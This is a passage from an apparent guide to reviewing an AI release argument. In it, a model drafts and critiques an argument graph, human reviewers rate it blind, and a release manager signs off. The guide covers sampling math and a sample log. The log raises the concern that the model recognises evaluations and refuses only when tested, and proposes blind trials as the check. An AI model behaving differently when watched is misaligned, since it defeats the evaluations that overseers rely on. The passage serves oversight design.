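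1. The developer fixes the wording of the argument and decides whether the graph should record what the text meant or make the best case for C2. The log stores this version.
2. The model drafts the graph. It proposes P3 (in deployment, the model will respond as it did in the evaluation) and P4 (the evaluation included every kind of harmful request that customers will make). The developer accepts, rewrites or rejects each one, and the log records who proposed it.
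3. A validator checks the structure, and a solver checks the step from P1 and P2 to C1. A model that hasn't seen the original text puts the formulas back into English. One reviewer compares the two versions before seeing the solver's result.
4. Each reviewer works alone, without seeing the model's comments or the other reviewer's. They record whether each step is valid, defeasible or bad, how probable C2 is, and every objection they can think of. The software locks these entries.
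5. The model reviews the graph. For the step from C1 to C2, it gives countermodels and specific objections, with quotations where a source exists, but no overall grade.
6. The reviewers rule on each flag as genuine, mistaken or unresolved, and give a reason. They may then change their own estimates, and the log keeps both figures.
7. The engineer confirms P2 from the test report and checks a random sample of the transcripts behind P1.
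8. The release manager decides whether the remaining doubts about C2 are acceptable, and signs the decision with a list of what would reopen it.

Only step 7 allows a guarantee like the one for matrices, because the records are fixed and the engineer can sample them at random. If the graders wrongly recorded a refusal in at least 5 percent of the transcripts, the chance that 59 random transcripts would all look correct is below 5 percent. If the engineer might overlook one bad transcript in ten, the sample should contain 66 for the same guarantee. A clean sample still wouldn't prove P1, which is about every harmful request, so the developer should either weaken P1 to match the evidence or have someone check all the transcripts.

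No sample of old transcripts can settle U, because a model that recognises tests would have refused in all of them. For that, the reviewers need the blind trial proposed on the defeater card for U. The release manager could decide to wait for the trial, or release the model to a small group of customers with monitoring. The log entry for this step might look like this:

```
Step            C1 to C2, version 3 of the text
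Added premises  P3 and P4: proposed by the model,
                accepted by the developer
Before model    Reviewer A: defeasible, C2 at 70%
                Reviewer B: defeasible, C2 at 85%
Model's flag    U: this model can tell when someone is evaluating it
Ruling          Genuine and serious (A and B)
After model     A: 55%, B: 75%; no evidence yet against U
Still open      Blind trial (engineer)
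Decision        No general release before the trial (release manager)
Reopen if       The model, its filters or the evaluation change
```

The figures from before and after the model's review show how far the review moved each person. If reviewers almost always end up agreeing with the model, they may have stopped checking it. A team can test this by planting a few known faults in practice graphs and a few false flags among the model's comments. After ten or twenty reviews, the team could replace the 90 and 10 percent assumed above with its own figures, both for the model and for the people reading its flags.
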